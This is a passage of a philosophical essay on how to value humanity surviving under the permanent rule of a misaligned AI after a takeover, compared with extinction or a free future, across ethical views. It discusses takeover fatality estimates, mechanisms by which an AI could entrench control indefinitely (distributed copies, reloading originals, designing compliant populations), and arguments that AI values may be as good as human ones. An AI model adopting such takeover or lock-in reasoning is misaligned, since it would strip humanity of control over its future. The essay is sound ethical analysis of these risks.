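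Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling might average the answers. If she had equal confidence in the proportional view and in a *W*₀ of 10¹², she would average scores of 10⁻¹⁶ and 1 and put custody at about 0.5. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is implausible. When astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone averaging in this way would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view more than a billionfold. She could instead assume that the first few lives have the same value on both views. The best future is then worth 10³² and the reserve 10¹⁶ on the proportional view, while each is worth about 10¹² on the bounded view. The reserve's average value is then about 10⁻¹⁶ of the best future's.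 A ceiling therefore gives custody a high score only for someone who is fairly sure that the ceiling exists and is low.

### Why the AI's own civilisation can cancel out

The AI might fill the rest of the universe with happy minds, miserable ones or unconscious machinery. If it would do the same whether it killed humans or kept them, we don't need to know which in order to compare custody with extinction. Let *A* be the value of everything it builds elsewhere and *R* the value of the survivors' lives. If values simply add up, then

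custody − extinction = (*A* + *R*) − *A* = *R*.

*A* drops out whatever its size or sign, leaving only the value of the lives people would live in custody.

*A* still affects how both outcomes compare with a good human-directed future. If the AI's civilisation is nearly as valuable as the best feasible future, custody and human extinction both lose little value. If it is full of suffering, both could be worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this by defining extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with good lives, that would not count as extinction under this definition and so would not score 0.

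The cancellation isn't quite exact, because an AI that killed everyone could use the Earth as well. On Bostrom's assumptions, the sunlight that falls on Earth could support 2.5 × 10²⁵ years of emulated life, compared with 10¹⁸ years of human life in the reserve. If the emulated minds would have good lives, sparing humanity gives up 25 million times as much life as it saves. On a strictly impartial and proportional view, custody would then be worse than extinction. Most people would answer that making better use of their sunlight doesn't justify killing a billion people, which is a claim about what people are owed and isn't captured by adding up value.

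### When it does not cancel

The AI's civilisation matters a great deal if the alternative to custody is extinction from another cause. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, contrasts an AI takeover with an asteroid strike. An asteroid could leave a universe with no complex life descended from Earth, whereas a takeover would probably leave an AI civilisation. Custody is better than the asteroid strike by *A* + *R*, the value of the AI's civilisation plus the value of the reserve. On the proportional view, if *A* is a millionth of the value of the best feasible future, it is ten billion times the value of the reserve. If *A* is negative by the same amount, the asteroid strike is the better outcome.

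The terms also don't cancel if we compare an AI that spares people with a different AI that doesn't, since the two would probably build different things. An AI that cared enough about humans to keep them might care about other minds too.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe also prevents the cancellation. Custody is then better than extinction by *f*(*A* + *R*) − *f*(*A*), which depends on *A*. Ignoring aliens, if *W*₀ is 10¹² and the AI builds nothing of value, the survivors' 10¹⁶ lives take the universe from 0 almost to the ceiling. If the AI creates 10³¹ good lives, the universe is already at the ceiling and the survivors add practically nothing. The importance of saving humanity would then depend on whether some machines in other galaxies were conscious. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a similar objection about ancient societies and aliens, whose lives seem irrelevant to what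 we should do today.

If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, aliens drop out of the calculation, but perhaps the AI does not. People built the AI, so its civilisation could count as part of that difference.

### Could an AI civilisation be as good as a human one?

Some people think a future directed by AI might be about as good as one directed by humans. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of Effective Altruism Forum posts, calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary" from an impartial moral perspective. Barnett would give AIs some control of the future for the same reason he would give it to human children, who might not share his values either.

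Barnett's longer case, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, begins with consciousness. Octopuses and humans are both widely believed to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may arise readily in any sufficiently complex mind. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might feel satisfaction when it succeeded. Barnett doesn't find this satisfaction obviously less worthwhile than what a person feels at owning a luxury watch.

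He then questions how much good humans would do with the universe. Few people are total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of wellbeing, and he expects most people to spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the machines serving them were conscious would depend on which kind was cheaper to run, as it might under a misaligned AI. AIs trained on human writing would also pick up human moral concepts. He concludes that it is unclear on total utilitarian grounds whether making AIs share human preferences does any good, though he thinks it clearly benefits living people.

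If Barnett is right, custody loses little compared with a human-directed future, because most of the value in either future comes from sources other than humans. By the same reasoning, human extinction would lose little beyond the lives of the people killed, so his argument doesn't make custody much better than extinction.

A commenter on the essay objects that we should ask who would deliberately use resources for good, rather than how much value would arise by accident. Computation devoted to producing good lives could contain far more value than computation that happens to be conscious while it does economic work. Only a minority needs to have this aim. If 10% of people wanted to create good lives and 90% wanted status, the 90% might spend their money on prime land or the most attractive stars and sell their computing power cheaply. Barnett answers that misaligned AIs might also create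 good lives on purpose, perhaps more readily than humans would. That is possible, but we know that some humans have this aim, while we would only be guessing that a misaligned AI did.

The guess would be safer if all highly intelligent minds came to want what is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to doubt this in its discussion of an immortal human dictator. He could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid arguments that might change his mind. An AI with fixed aims could do the same.

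Human control doesn't guarantee a good future either. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that locking in roughly current human values would probably miss almost all possible value, and makes a case for handing decisions to AIs that revise their values through careful reflection. But if such a handover is wise, people who are still in control can study the candidate AIs and choose one, whereas survivors of an AI takeover are left with whichever AI happened to win.

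### Replacing humanity on purpose

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further than Barnett and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. He assumes that people will be able to build minds with every morally relevant capacity humans have, and that these minds need not inherit human cruelty, ageing or unfulfillable desires. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves through pollution that made future generations much worse off, even if different people would be born as a result. Shiller sees no clear distinction between that principle and a duty to make future generations much better off when we would sacrifice little to do so. He concludes that if artificial beings would live much better lives with fewer resources, the decent course is to let them take our place.

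He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would have artificial successors, or fewer human children than the one before. Some object that struggle and imperfection make human lives valuable. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections were good for their creations, and that evolution is very unlikely to have given humans the ideal amount of misery. He grants that medicine might perfect humans instead, but he expects that to be harder than starting from scratch, and human bodies would still need food and space.

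Shiller comes close to describing custody when he answers a third objection, that humans add to the world's diversity. He allows that a "token number" of people could live on in small communities, because preserving what is valuable about a species probably doesn't require many members. On this view, the billion people in the reserve are far more than necessary, and most of their resources should go to artificial minds. The philosopher John Danaher gives a different reason to welcome successors in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that our own lives could be more meaningful if human-like lives continue after we die.

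Neither argument transfers easily to a takeover. The successors Shiller describes have excellent lives because people designed them that way, and the last humans give way willingly. Nobody would have selected a misaligned AI's descendants for happiness or resemblance to people. Shiller also admits that his conclusion may lead sceptics to reject one of his premises, such as the claim that people can create conscious machines and know they have done so. If the AI's machines were not conscious, the small human population that Shiller would keep for variety could be the only thing of value left.

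## What a chance of regaining control is worth

On the proportional view, a permanent reserve is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. But survivors might regain some of that future if the AI lost control of them or changed its mind. Extinction leaves no realistic chance of this, although Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity atom for atom.

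Let *s* be the share of the endowment that survivors keep, *p* the probability that they later regain control or receive more, and *r* the additional share still available to them when that happens. The expected value of custody is then

*V* = (1 − *p*) × *s* + *p* × (*s* + *r*) = *s* + *p* × *r*.

Suppose *s* is 10⁻¹⁶, the reserve's share. Suppose also that the survivors have a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of regaining control, and that 1% of the endowment (*r*) would be left for them if they did. The second term is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, a hundred million times the first, so nearly all the value of custody comes from the chance of regaining control. With *r* at 1%, that chance is worth more than the reserve as long as *p* is above one in a hundred trillion.

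A score of 10⁻⁸ is still almost exactly as bad as extinction. For custody to score 0.1, survivors would need something like a 20% chance of recovering half the endowment.

The formula also assumes that people would use what they recovered as well as anyone could. If they achieved only a thousandth of its potential, the second term in the example would fall to 10⁻¹¹, which is still 100,000 times *s*. The chance of release matters much less if value has a low ceiling, because a reserve that already scores 0.1 would then gain less than a millionth from a one-in-a-million chance of anything better. The chance also adds nothing for someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore probabilities that small.

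### How much would be left

Cosmic expansion reduces *r* slowly. By Ord's figures, a delay of 100 million years puts about 2% of the reachable galaxies out of range, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%.

The AI could reduce *r* much faster by claiming those galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that it could launch probes to billions of them with about six hours of the Sun's energy output. Most of the probes would take billions of years to arrive, but humans who regained control of Earth in the meantime could not overtake them.

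How much the survivors recovered would then depend on whether the AI's distant outposts obeyed them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that each probe would build a radio telescope to receive further instructions. On Ord's figures, instructions sent a billion years late could still reach about 80% of the galaxies reachable now. But an AI that wanted to protect its aims would be very unlikely to build outposts that obeyed whoever captured the transmitter. Star systems might also be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first to settle them could keep them indefinitely.

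In the table, *p* stays at one in a million. The Local Group is the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity binds to it.

| What survivors recover | *r* | *p* × *r* | Compared with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything still reachable after a billion years | 0.8 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 billion times |
| 1% of the endowment | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million times |
| The Local Group only | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 30 times |

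### How an AI could keep control

MacAskill thinks history is a poor guide to *p*. No human regime has lasted more than a few thousand years, which might suggest that *p* is high, but rulers have lost control because they died, because their successors wanted different things, or because of inventions, invasions and their own mistakes. Advanced AI could remove most of these causes.

MacAskill summarises an argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, about how a dominant power could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would build an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) whose goal was to enforce the constitution. It would give this AI control of the police and the military, including the power to stop anyone from building disloyal machines. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that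 no single disaster could destroy them all. Whenever newer systems had learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that their goals were still the same. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

An AI that had taken over could do all this with its own aims instead of a constitution. It would not age, and it could fill every important post with copies of itself. Once it had reached technological maturity, no new invention could surprise it.

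Preventing revolt could be even easier. MacAskill expects that a ruler with this technology could design people who endorsed the regime, and would then not need to watch them. The managed population is already close to being like that. People in the self-governing reserve could still want to escape, so their *p* should be higher. If *p* were one in a million for them and one in a billion for the managed population, the reserve would be worth about a thousand times as much in the 1% example, even if daily life in both were equally pleasant.

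These mechanisms would have to be extremely reliable to make custody permanent. If the AI had a one-in-ten-million chance of losing control in each century, it would have about a 63% chance of losing it over a billion years, or ten million centuries. To keep the total risk to one in a million, it would need to keep the risk per century to about one in ten trillion. Thorstad's objection to very long human futures, that even a small constant risk will eventually end a civilisation, applies equally to the AI's rule.

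The usual reply is that the risk would not stay constant. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a ruler who is secure for ten years uses them to become secure for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. At that rate, about 27 terms would cover a billion years. If each term carried a 1% risk of failure, the total risk would be about 24%. That is far less than a constant risk of 1% per decade would produce, but far more than one in a million. To reach one in a million, the AI's risk of failure would also have to fall with each term.

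Nobody has tested any of this, and some people who discuss lock-in admit that claims about its duration have little support. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his own treatment of societies stable for billions of years is "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment relies partly on informal notes by Riedel. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that one power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. He thinks this would require a single AI to pull far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. That objection is weaker here, because custody begins with an AI already in control. But Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth to face alien rivals in roughly a billion years.

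### What might loosen its hold

Aliens might break the AI's monopoly without benefiting humans. The same is true of most other ways the AI could lose control, so *p* is the chance that it loses control multiplied by the chance that humans benefit if it does.

If several AIs share power, they might go to war, and one side might free the survivors to weaken another. But it's hard to see what a billion people could contribute to a war between superintelligences, and they might easily die in it. The AIs would also have good reasons to avoid fighting. MacAskill thinks that countries able to inspect each other's AI systems could build enforcers loyal to a treaty, and rival AIs could presumably do the same. If defence were much easier than attack, they could divide up the galaxies and stay at peace without a treaty.

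The AI's values might also drift, particularly across outposts millions of light years apart. Ord thinks it is unclear whether a civilisation's values would generally drift for better or worse. An AI whose values had drifted might come to care about human freedom, or stop caring about humans at all. Reloading the original AI would guard against either change.

The survivors' best hope may be that the AI gives them more because it wants to. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later cede power or reconsider his values, though he expects that a dictator would more likely try to entrench himself. An AI that kept humans alive out of some concern for them might be open to persuasion. But a mild concern would probably produce only a modest gift, for a reason that *Beyond Existential Risk* gives when discussing how people spend great wealth. People soon have enough of some goods, while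 they want others without limit. Suppose the AI's satisfaction is

*U* = *k* × ln(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is what it gives humans and *y* is what it spends on its other aims. Another unit for humans adds *k* ÷ *x*, and another unit for its other aims adds 1, so it stops giving when *x* reaches *k*. Conquering a billion more galaxies would not make it any more generous.

On the proportional view, a small gift can be worth less than a large recovery that is much less likely. A 10% chance of receiving one galaxy out of 20 billion adds 5 × 10⁻¹² to the value of custody. The one-in-a-million chance of recovering 1% of everything adds 2,000 times as much, although the survivors themselves would surely prefer the chance of a galaxy.

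### Judging a takeover before its end

Custody is by definition lasting, so saying that a takeover has led to custody is a forecast. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat lock-in the same way, saying that a feature of the world becomes locked in when people go from real uncertainty about how it will turn out to a much smaller set of likely possibilities. *what is lock in* quotes another definition, which requires only that the feature will very probably last for a very long time.

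Greaves describes two ways of judging a catastrophe, after the fact by the value actually lost and in advance by the expected value lost, which can lead to different conclusions about the same takeover. She imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and will almost certainly last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The takeover has about a 99% chance of being a catastrophe by the first standard, but by the second it is one as soon as it happens. If someone does overthrow the regime, Greaves would say that humanity suffered an existential catastrophe and later had an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future.

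The judgement in advance can be put into numbers. Let *E* be the expected value of humanity's future just before the takeover. The fraction lost is

(*E* − *V*) ÷ *E*.

Greaves leaves the threshold vague but suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. If *E* was 0.2 and custody offers a 1% chance of recovering everything, *V* is about 0.01 and the takeover destroys 95% of the expected value. With a 5% chance it destroys 75%, which is a catastrophe by the lower threshold but not by the higher one. If humanity was already doing so badly that *E* was only 0.02, a takeover that left a 1% chance of full recovery would destroy only half of the expected value.

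The probability also depends on whose evidence we use. In another of Greaves's examples, a resistance movement has good reason to hope for victory, but powerful AI has secretly made the regime permanent. People might keep hoping until the last of them died. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of *p* would collapse, yet Greaves thinks the discovery would not be a catastrophe. She therefore judges an event by what it would cause, rather than by how much worse the future looks to someone who learns of it. In the managed population, the AI could supply whatever evidence kept people calm, so an outsider could infer almost nothing from their confidence that they would one day be free.

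### When an escape route can lead somewhere worse

A financial option can't be worth less than nothing to its holder, who is free not to use it. Survivors have no such protection because they don't choose how custody ends. If it can improve, it can also deteriorate, so the formula needs another term:

*V* = *s* + *p* × *r* − *q* × *b*,

where *q* is the probability of a decline into suffering and *b* is how far below extinction that decline would go.

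The AI might instead kill the survivors later. On the proportional view, little of *s* would be lost, because it was tiny anyway, but killing them would end their chance of release. If in every century they were a thousand times more likely to be killed than freed, *p* could not exceed about one in a thousand, however long the AI's rule lasted. A *p* of one in a thousand would still be a thousand times higher than in the first example.

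If suffering counts as heavily as happiness, a decline confined to Earth would make *b* about as small as *s*. Such a decline could ruin a billion lives in every generation and barely change a total that depends on the fate of galaxies. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the proportional view. Suffering spread across 1% of the endowment would make *b* about 0.01. If *q* were then as large as *p*, the risk of this suffering would cancel the whole benefit of a possible escape. But an AI that had killed everyone might fill galaxies with suffering too, so *q* should include only the additional risk from keeping humans alive.

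The comparison also depends on what causes extinction. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives aliens around a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe. If those civilisations would be about as good as ours, an asteroid that killed only humans would leave far more expected value than human survival under AI control with a one-in-a-million chance of escape. After an AI takeover, the AI would probably occupy the territory itself, preventing either kind of replacement.

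If an AI has already won, even a tiny *p* is a strong reason to want it to spare people, provided that survival does not bring an equally large risk of something worse. Before a takeover, the size of *p* matters much more. At *V* = 10⁻⁸, no increase in the chance of custody could make up for losing one percentage point of the best feasible future. With a 10% chance of recovering 80% of the endowment, *V* would be 0.08, and raising the chance of custody by 12.5 percentage points would make up for the same loss.

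## Whether only existing people count, or also those who might have lived

On the proportional view, nearly all of what is lost under custody would have belonged to people who will now never be born. If never existing harms nobody, we can leave the galaxies out and consider only how a takeover would affect the eight billion people alive today. The outcome may still be bad, but the calculation is very different.

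### Parfit's three outcomes

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) argues that a war that kills everyone would be much worse than one that kills 99% of people, because of what the remaining 1% would have gone on to do. If a long human history were a day, Parfit writes, everything up to now would fill only a fraction of a second. He guessed that most people think the first 99% of deaths make the greater difference, and a later study described by the Prindle Institute (2022) confirmed this.

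A bloodless AI takeover resembles neither war. The 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people today and leave 80 million, whose descendants could still do anything humanity might have done. The takeover would kill nobody and close off that future for good. Anyone concerned mainly with living people should find the war incomparably worse. Anyone who shares Parfit's reason for dreading the last 1% should probably find the takeover worse, because it leaves survivors without the open future that made their survival so important to him. (This assumes that the survivors of the war rebuild. Greaves counts a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns as an existential catastrophe too.)

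Parfit expected two groups to agree with him, but they would judge survival under AI control differently. Classical utilitarians care about the lost happiness, so for them the size of the loss depends on whether we count only life on Earth, as Parfit did, or also life beyond it. The other group cares little about total happiness and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. Parfit thought the highest achievements of these kinds lay in future centuries. For this group, the loss doesn't depend on whether we count life beyond Earth. People under AI control might still produce wonderful music, but it is hard to see how their community could become wholly just under a ruler that answers to no one.

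During the Cold War, people argued over a similar choice: whether it was better to be red or dead. McMahan (1986) objected that the question was too narrow, perhaps above all because it ignored what nuclear war would do to future generations. Counting those generations strengthens the case for surrender if the alternative is extinction, but can weaken it if resistance offers a fair chance of a free future, particularly if surrender would mean permanent rule by an AI.

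### What makes an outcome worse for people

The philosopher Jan Narveson, who took a person-affecting view, concluded that making people happy is good but making happy people is neutral, since nobody benefits from coming into existence. Parfit thinks we can reasonably say that people do benefit from coming into existence with lives worth living, and he works out what follows. He distinguishes a narrow sense of "worse for people" from a wide one:

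- Narrow: outcome X is worse than Y if X would be worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in X.
- Wide: outcome X is worse than Y if X would be less good for the people who exist in X than Y would be for the people who exist in Y.

On the narrow principle, extinction is clearly worse than comfortable custody because it kills people who already exist. Custody may also be worse than a free future for people alive when the AI takes over, but it isn't worse for their descendants, almost none of whom would exist in a free future. Greaves notes that even helping someone across the road can change which people are born later, and an AI takeover would change far more. A free future wouldn't have been better for a girl born in the third century of the reserve, because she wouldn't have existed in it.

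Parfit treats this kind of result as a reason to reject the narrow principle. In his case of Depletion, one generation uses up resources and leaves its successors with a lower quality of life. The successors have lives worth living and owe their existence to the policy, so it is not worse for any of them, yet something seems wrong with it. Custody resembles Depletion on a larger scale. In the managed population, the AI also controls reproduction and could make each generation's life a little emptier than the last. As long as those lives stayed worth living, the narrow principle would imply no objection on behalf of anyone born after the takeover.

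The wide principle solves this problem, but one version of it adds up the benefits to everyone who exists in each outcome, and a free future across the galaxies contains vastly more benefits than the reserve. Parfit points out that this version restates the impersonal total view in person-affecting terms. Judging outcomes by what is good for people therefore doesn't by itself show that custody is much better than extinction.

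Judging outcomes by the average benefit per person makes survival under AI control look better, because population size then doesn't matter. If people under AI control lived as well as people in the best feasible future, the two outcomes would be equally good. But this principle has strange consequences. Parfit imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile, with only enough antidote for France, the best-off nation. The surviving French are slightly worse off without the rest of the world, yet the average quality of life rises, so the principle counts this as an improvement. By the same reasoning, an AI that let every nation but the happiest die out could produce a better outcome than one that preserved them all.

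### Happy and miserable descendants

Some people give weight to the misery a possible person would suffer, but not to the happiness one would enjoy. In Parfit's example, a woman knows that any child she conceives now would live only a few years, in pain that nobody could fully relieve. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for her to conceive. Many of them also think that a couple who could have a happy child have no moral reason to do so. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry.

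Under the Asymmetry, happy descendants add nothing to the value of survival, however many there are, but every wretched life counts against it. If the eight billion people alive at the takeover have 40 years left on average, sparing them saves 320 billion years of life. A reserve that lasts a billion years would contain 10¹⁸ years of life. If just one in three million of those years were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the misery would outweigh the benefit to the people who were spared.

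A free future in which humans settled other star systems would face the same objection on a far larger scale, so a strict believer in the Asymmetry might rank extinction above both that future and survival under AI control. Parfit found it implausible that a future with ten billion decent lives for each wretched one could be worse than having no future people. Most people drawn to the Asymmetry would presumably want to weaken it rather than accept that conclusion.

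### The sum for people alive now

We could instead count only people who are already alive. The figure of 40 remaining years comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He also estimates that people would live about 1,400 years on average if much better medicine kept everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Bostrom has an aligned AI in mind, but a misaligned AI with some concern for its humans could probably supply the same medicine using few of its resources. The survivors would then be better off than people today, at least in health and length of life.

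Not everyone would live to receive it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that about 35% of people would die if it didn't. The expected proportion of deaths is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, or its industry might later wreck the environment they live in. Greenblatt gives less weight to the possibility that an AI would actively want people dead. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. His estimate also relies on AIs probably having at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive. A commenter replies that a slight motivation would usually not be enough, because the AI would prefer to use the same resources for something else.

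In the custody scenario humanity has already avoided extinction, so only the 35% applies, which means 2.8 billion deaths. The table gives the total years of life remaining to the present population, along with a score on a scale where extinction is 0 and a free future of 1,400-year lives is 1. In this score, a year in custody counts as no worse than a year of freedom.

| Lifespan in custody | Nobody dies in the takeover | 35% die |
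|---|---|---|
| 40 more years | 320 billion (0.03) | 208 billion (0.02) |
| 1,400 more years | 11.2 trillion (1) | 7.3 trillion (0.65) |

Whether the AI shares its medicine matters far more here than whether it kills a third of the population. If it shares the medicine, custody is much better than extinction, even after 2.8 billion deaths. If it leaves people to grow old, custody is nearly as bad as extinction on this scale, even though they would live as long as they now expect to.

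That low score assumes that a person's thousandth year is worth as much to her as her next one. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future by 3% a year. Using his mortality figures, they would give ordinary lifespans in custody a score of about 0.56 if nobody died. In another of his models, each additional year is worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics, and the score rises only from 0.03 to about 0.07. Some people think that about seventy years make a full life and that more would add little. On their view, most people would lose very little in custody without new medicine. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

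The top of the scale could also be much too low. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since uploaded minds with backup copies might last vastly longer. If existing people divided Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, each would get two and a half. Someone whose benefit kept growing in proportion to the matter they had would lose almost everything in custody. Counting only existing people therefore avoids the proportional argument only if there is a limit to how much one person can gain from a galaxy. Such a limit very likely exists for anyone who remains recognisably human.

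The figures in the table also let some people's extra centuries make up for other people's deaths. If 35% of people died, the survivors would need to live only about 62 more years on average for the total years of life remaining to match what the present population has now. Many people will deny that these outcomes are equally good, and they can do so without caring about future generations.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent into extremely different people, for instance by rewiring their brains so that they approve of it. By this definition, an AI that created the managed population this way would have killed the original people, even if it claimed to have spared them. The definition doesn't cover children who grow up under the AI's influence, because they have no earlier selves to replace.

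Greenblatt doubts that people should act very differently depending on whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, since humans would lose control of the future in either case. That is easy to accept on an impersonal view. If only existing people count, the difference is 5.2 billion lives, and hardly anything could matter more. The same disagreement arises over the size of the self-governing reserve. A population of eight billion might shrink to one billion because people had fewer children or because the AI killed seven in every eight. The reserve could be identical in both cases a billion years later, so the killings would hardly matter on a proportional view.

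### Would existing people accept the risk?

Bostrom uses his lifespans to ask whether people alive today should want anyone to build superintelligence at all. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone, and suppose that the only alternative is never to build it. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. He compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Near the end of the paper he adds that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher still, plausibly as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that such an AI would kill everyone.

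The 100% figure holds only if enough people survive a takeover and then live long enough under AI control. If a takeover killed half of everyone, which is roughly Greenblatt's estimate, the survivors would need to live more than 80 further years on average for certain misalignment to be better than the 40 years people can expect now. If they lived only their natural lifespans, the highest acceptable chance of misalignment would be about 98.6%. Both calculations again count a year under AI control as equal to a year of freedom. If it were worth half as much, the survivors would need more than 160 years.

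People in different circumstances would also disagree about the risk. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A dying woman might reasonably accept a takeover that her healthy grandson should dread, even if both expected to live comfortably under AI control.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His more detailed models often favour a short pause once the technology is ready, to make it safer. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's arithmetic is sound given his assumptions, but it would justify risking every later generation to lengthen the lives of people alive now, which is a good reason to doubt that only existing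 people matter.

### Why human extinction would be bad

Deaths alone can't explain why extinction would be so bad. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The important difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, which would also be true under AI custody.

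Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's absence would itself be bad. Some think extinction by superintelligence would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it caused. If an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last people died peacefully of old age, these philosophers would see nothing to regret. On their view, custody without killing avoids everything that makes extinction bad, though it might be bad for other reasons. Others think humanity's absence would be a further loss, perhaps of happiness, art, knowledge or moral agency. How much of that loss custody would prevent depends on which of these they value. A few think humanity's absence would be an improvement, because human life contains so much suffering or does so much damage to nature. Most of them still condemn killing people to bring it about. They might prefer custody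 in which births gradually stopped to custody that lasted a billion years.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She assesses them as a contractualist, holding roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot reject a principle, and she concludes that only the last two reasons, the harms to existing people, are admissible.

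On this account, an AI that took the galaxies but killed no one would escape the usual charge against extinction. It might still be to blame, because people living in custody exist and could object to having a ruler they can't remove. They might also suffer some of the trauma on learning that humanity would never again choose its own course. The account concerns whether an act is wrong, not how bad an outcome is, so it can't be used to measure how bad custody would be. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* challenges the account's assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing and have no claim to exist. If they do have such a claim, the people who would have filled the galaxies have one against the AI.

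### Valuing humanity itself

People can care about humanity's survival without trying to maximise the number of happy lives. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts that aim with the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake (has "final value") and that the right response is to sustain it. We protect a great cathedral without thinking that we must build as many more as possible. If humanity matters in this way, a reserve of a billion people could preserve most of what matters, and it would be no great loss if humans never used other galaxies.

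A lot then depends on what we mean by humanity. *‘Humanity’*, a paper that takes up Frick's argument, suggests that few people, when pressed, mean simply all the humans now living. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, distinct from its members. A company can disappear in a takeover even if every employee keeps their job, and humanity might likewise end, or become something lesser, while a billion humans live in good health. The self-governing reserve has a strong claim to continue humanity because its people still argue, legislate and pass on their own traditions. The managed population has a weaker claim because, although its members are human, the AI decides what they inherit.

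The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already value. He argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and many of the things we value are human activities or depend on them. Friendship, singing and jokes would all end with us. He also thinks that if people knew extinction was close, much of what they do would seem pointless to them. Custody does very well by this standard, because people in the reserve could keep their friendships and songs, and a composer could expect someone to hear her work in a thousand years. Projects that require human control of the future would be exceptions. For example, it would be hard to devote one's life to designing a better world government if an AI had already decided how the world is governed.

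Handfield also thinks the strongest reasons for humanity to continue come from people's own attachments and projects, but specifically those of the final few generations. People under AI control would have such reasons just as much, since each new generation would have children and unfinished work it cared about. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending the species, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice, though under AI control they might not be able to make it.

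These accounts all give little weight to a larger population for its own sake, so custody looks better on them than on the proportional view. It looks worse on them if it preserves little besides human bodies. The table shows how the main views rank the outcomes, assuming that life in custody is worth living for nearly everyone and that the free future goes well.

| View | Custody compared with extinction | Custody compared with a free future |
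|---|---|---|
| Impersonal total view, or benefits to people added up | Barely better, unless value has a low ceiling | Almost everything lost |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Much better | Worse only for people alive at the takeover |
| Average benefit per person | Better if lives in custody are good | Equal if lives are equally good |
| Strict Asymmetry | Worse if even a tiny share of later lives are miserable | Possibly better, because fewer people suffer |
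| Existing people's years of life | Far better with new medicine | Nearly equal with new medicine and no killing; about 0.03 without the medicine |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Avoids the objection to killing | No score, but people in custody may object to their treatment |
| Frick's final value of humanity | Much better if humanity itself survives | Close for the reserve, doubtful for the managed population |
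| Scheffler's valued activities | Much better | Some projects lost, most activities kept |
| Extinction as an improvement | Worse than a painless, voluntary end | Possibly better, if fewer people suffer or do damage |

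## Freedom and dignity when humans live at an AI's discretion

An AI could keep a billion people healthy for a billion years without hurting any of them, and they could still object to living under a ruler they can't remove. Samuel Butler seems to have felt a similar objection when he called for war on machines that he expected to treat people well. Political philosophers have a well-developed account that might explain this objection, in which people who live at someone else's discretion are unfree, however well they are treated.

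### The kindly master

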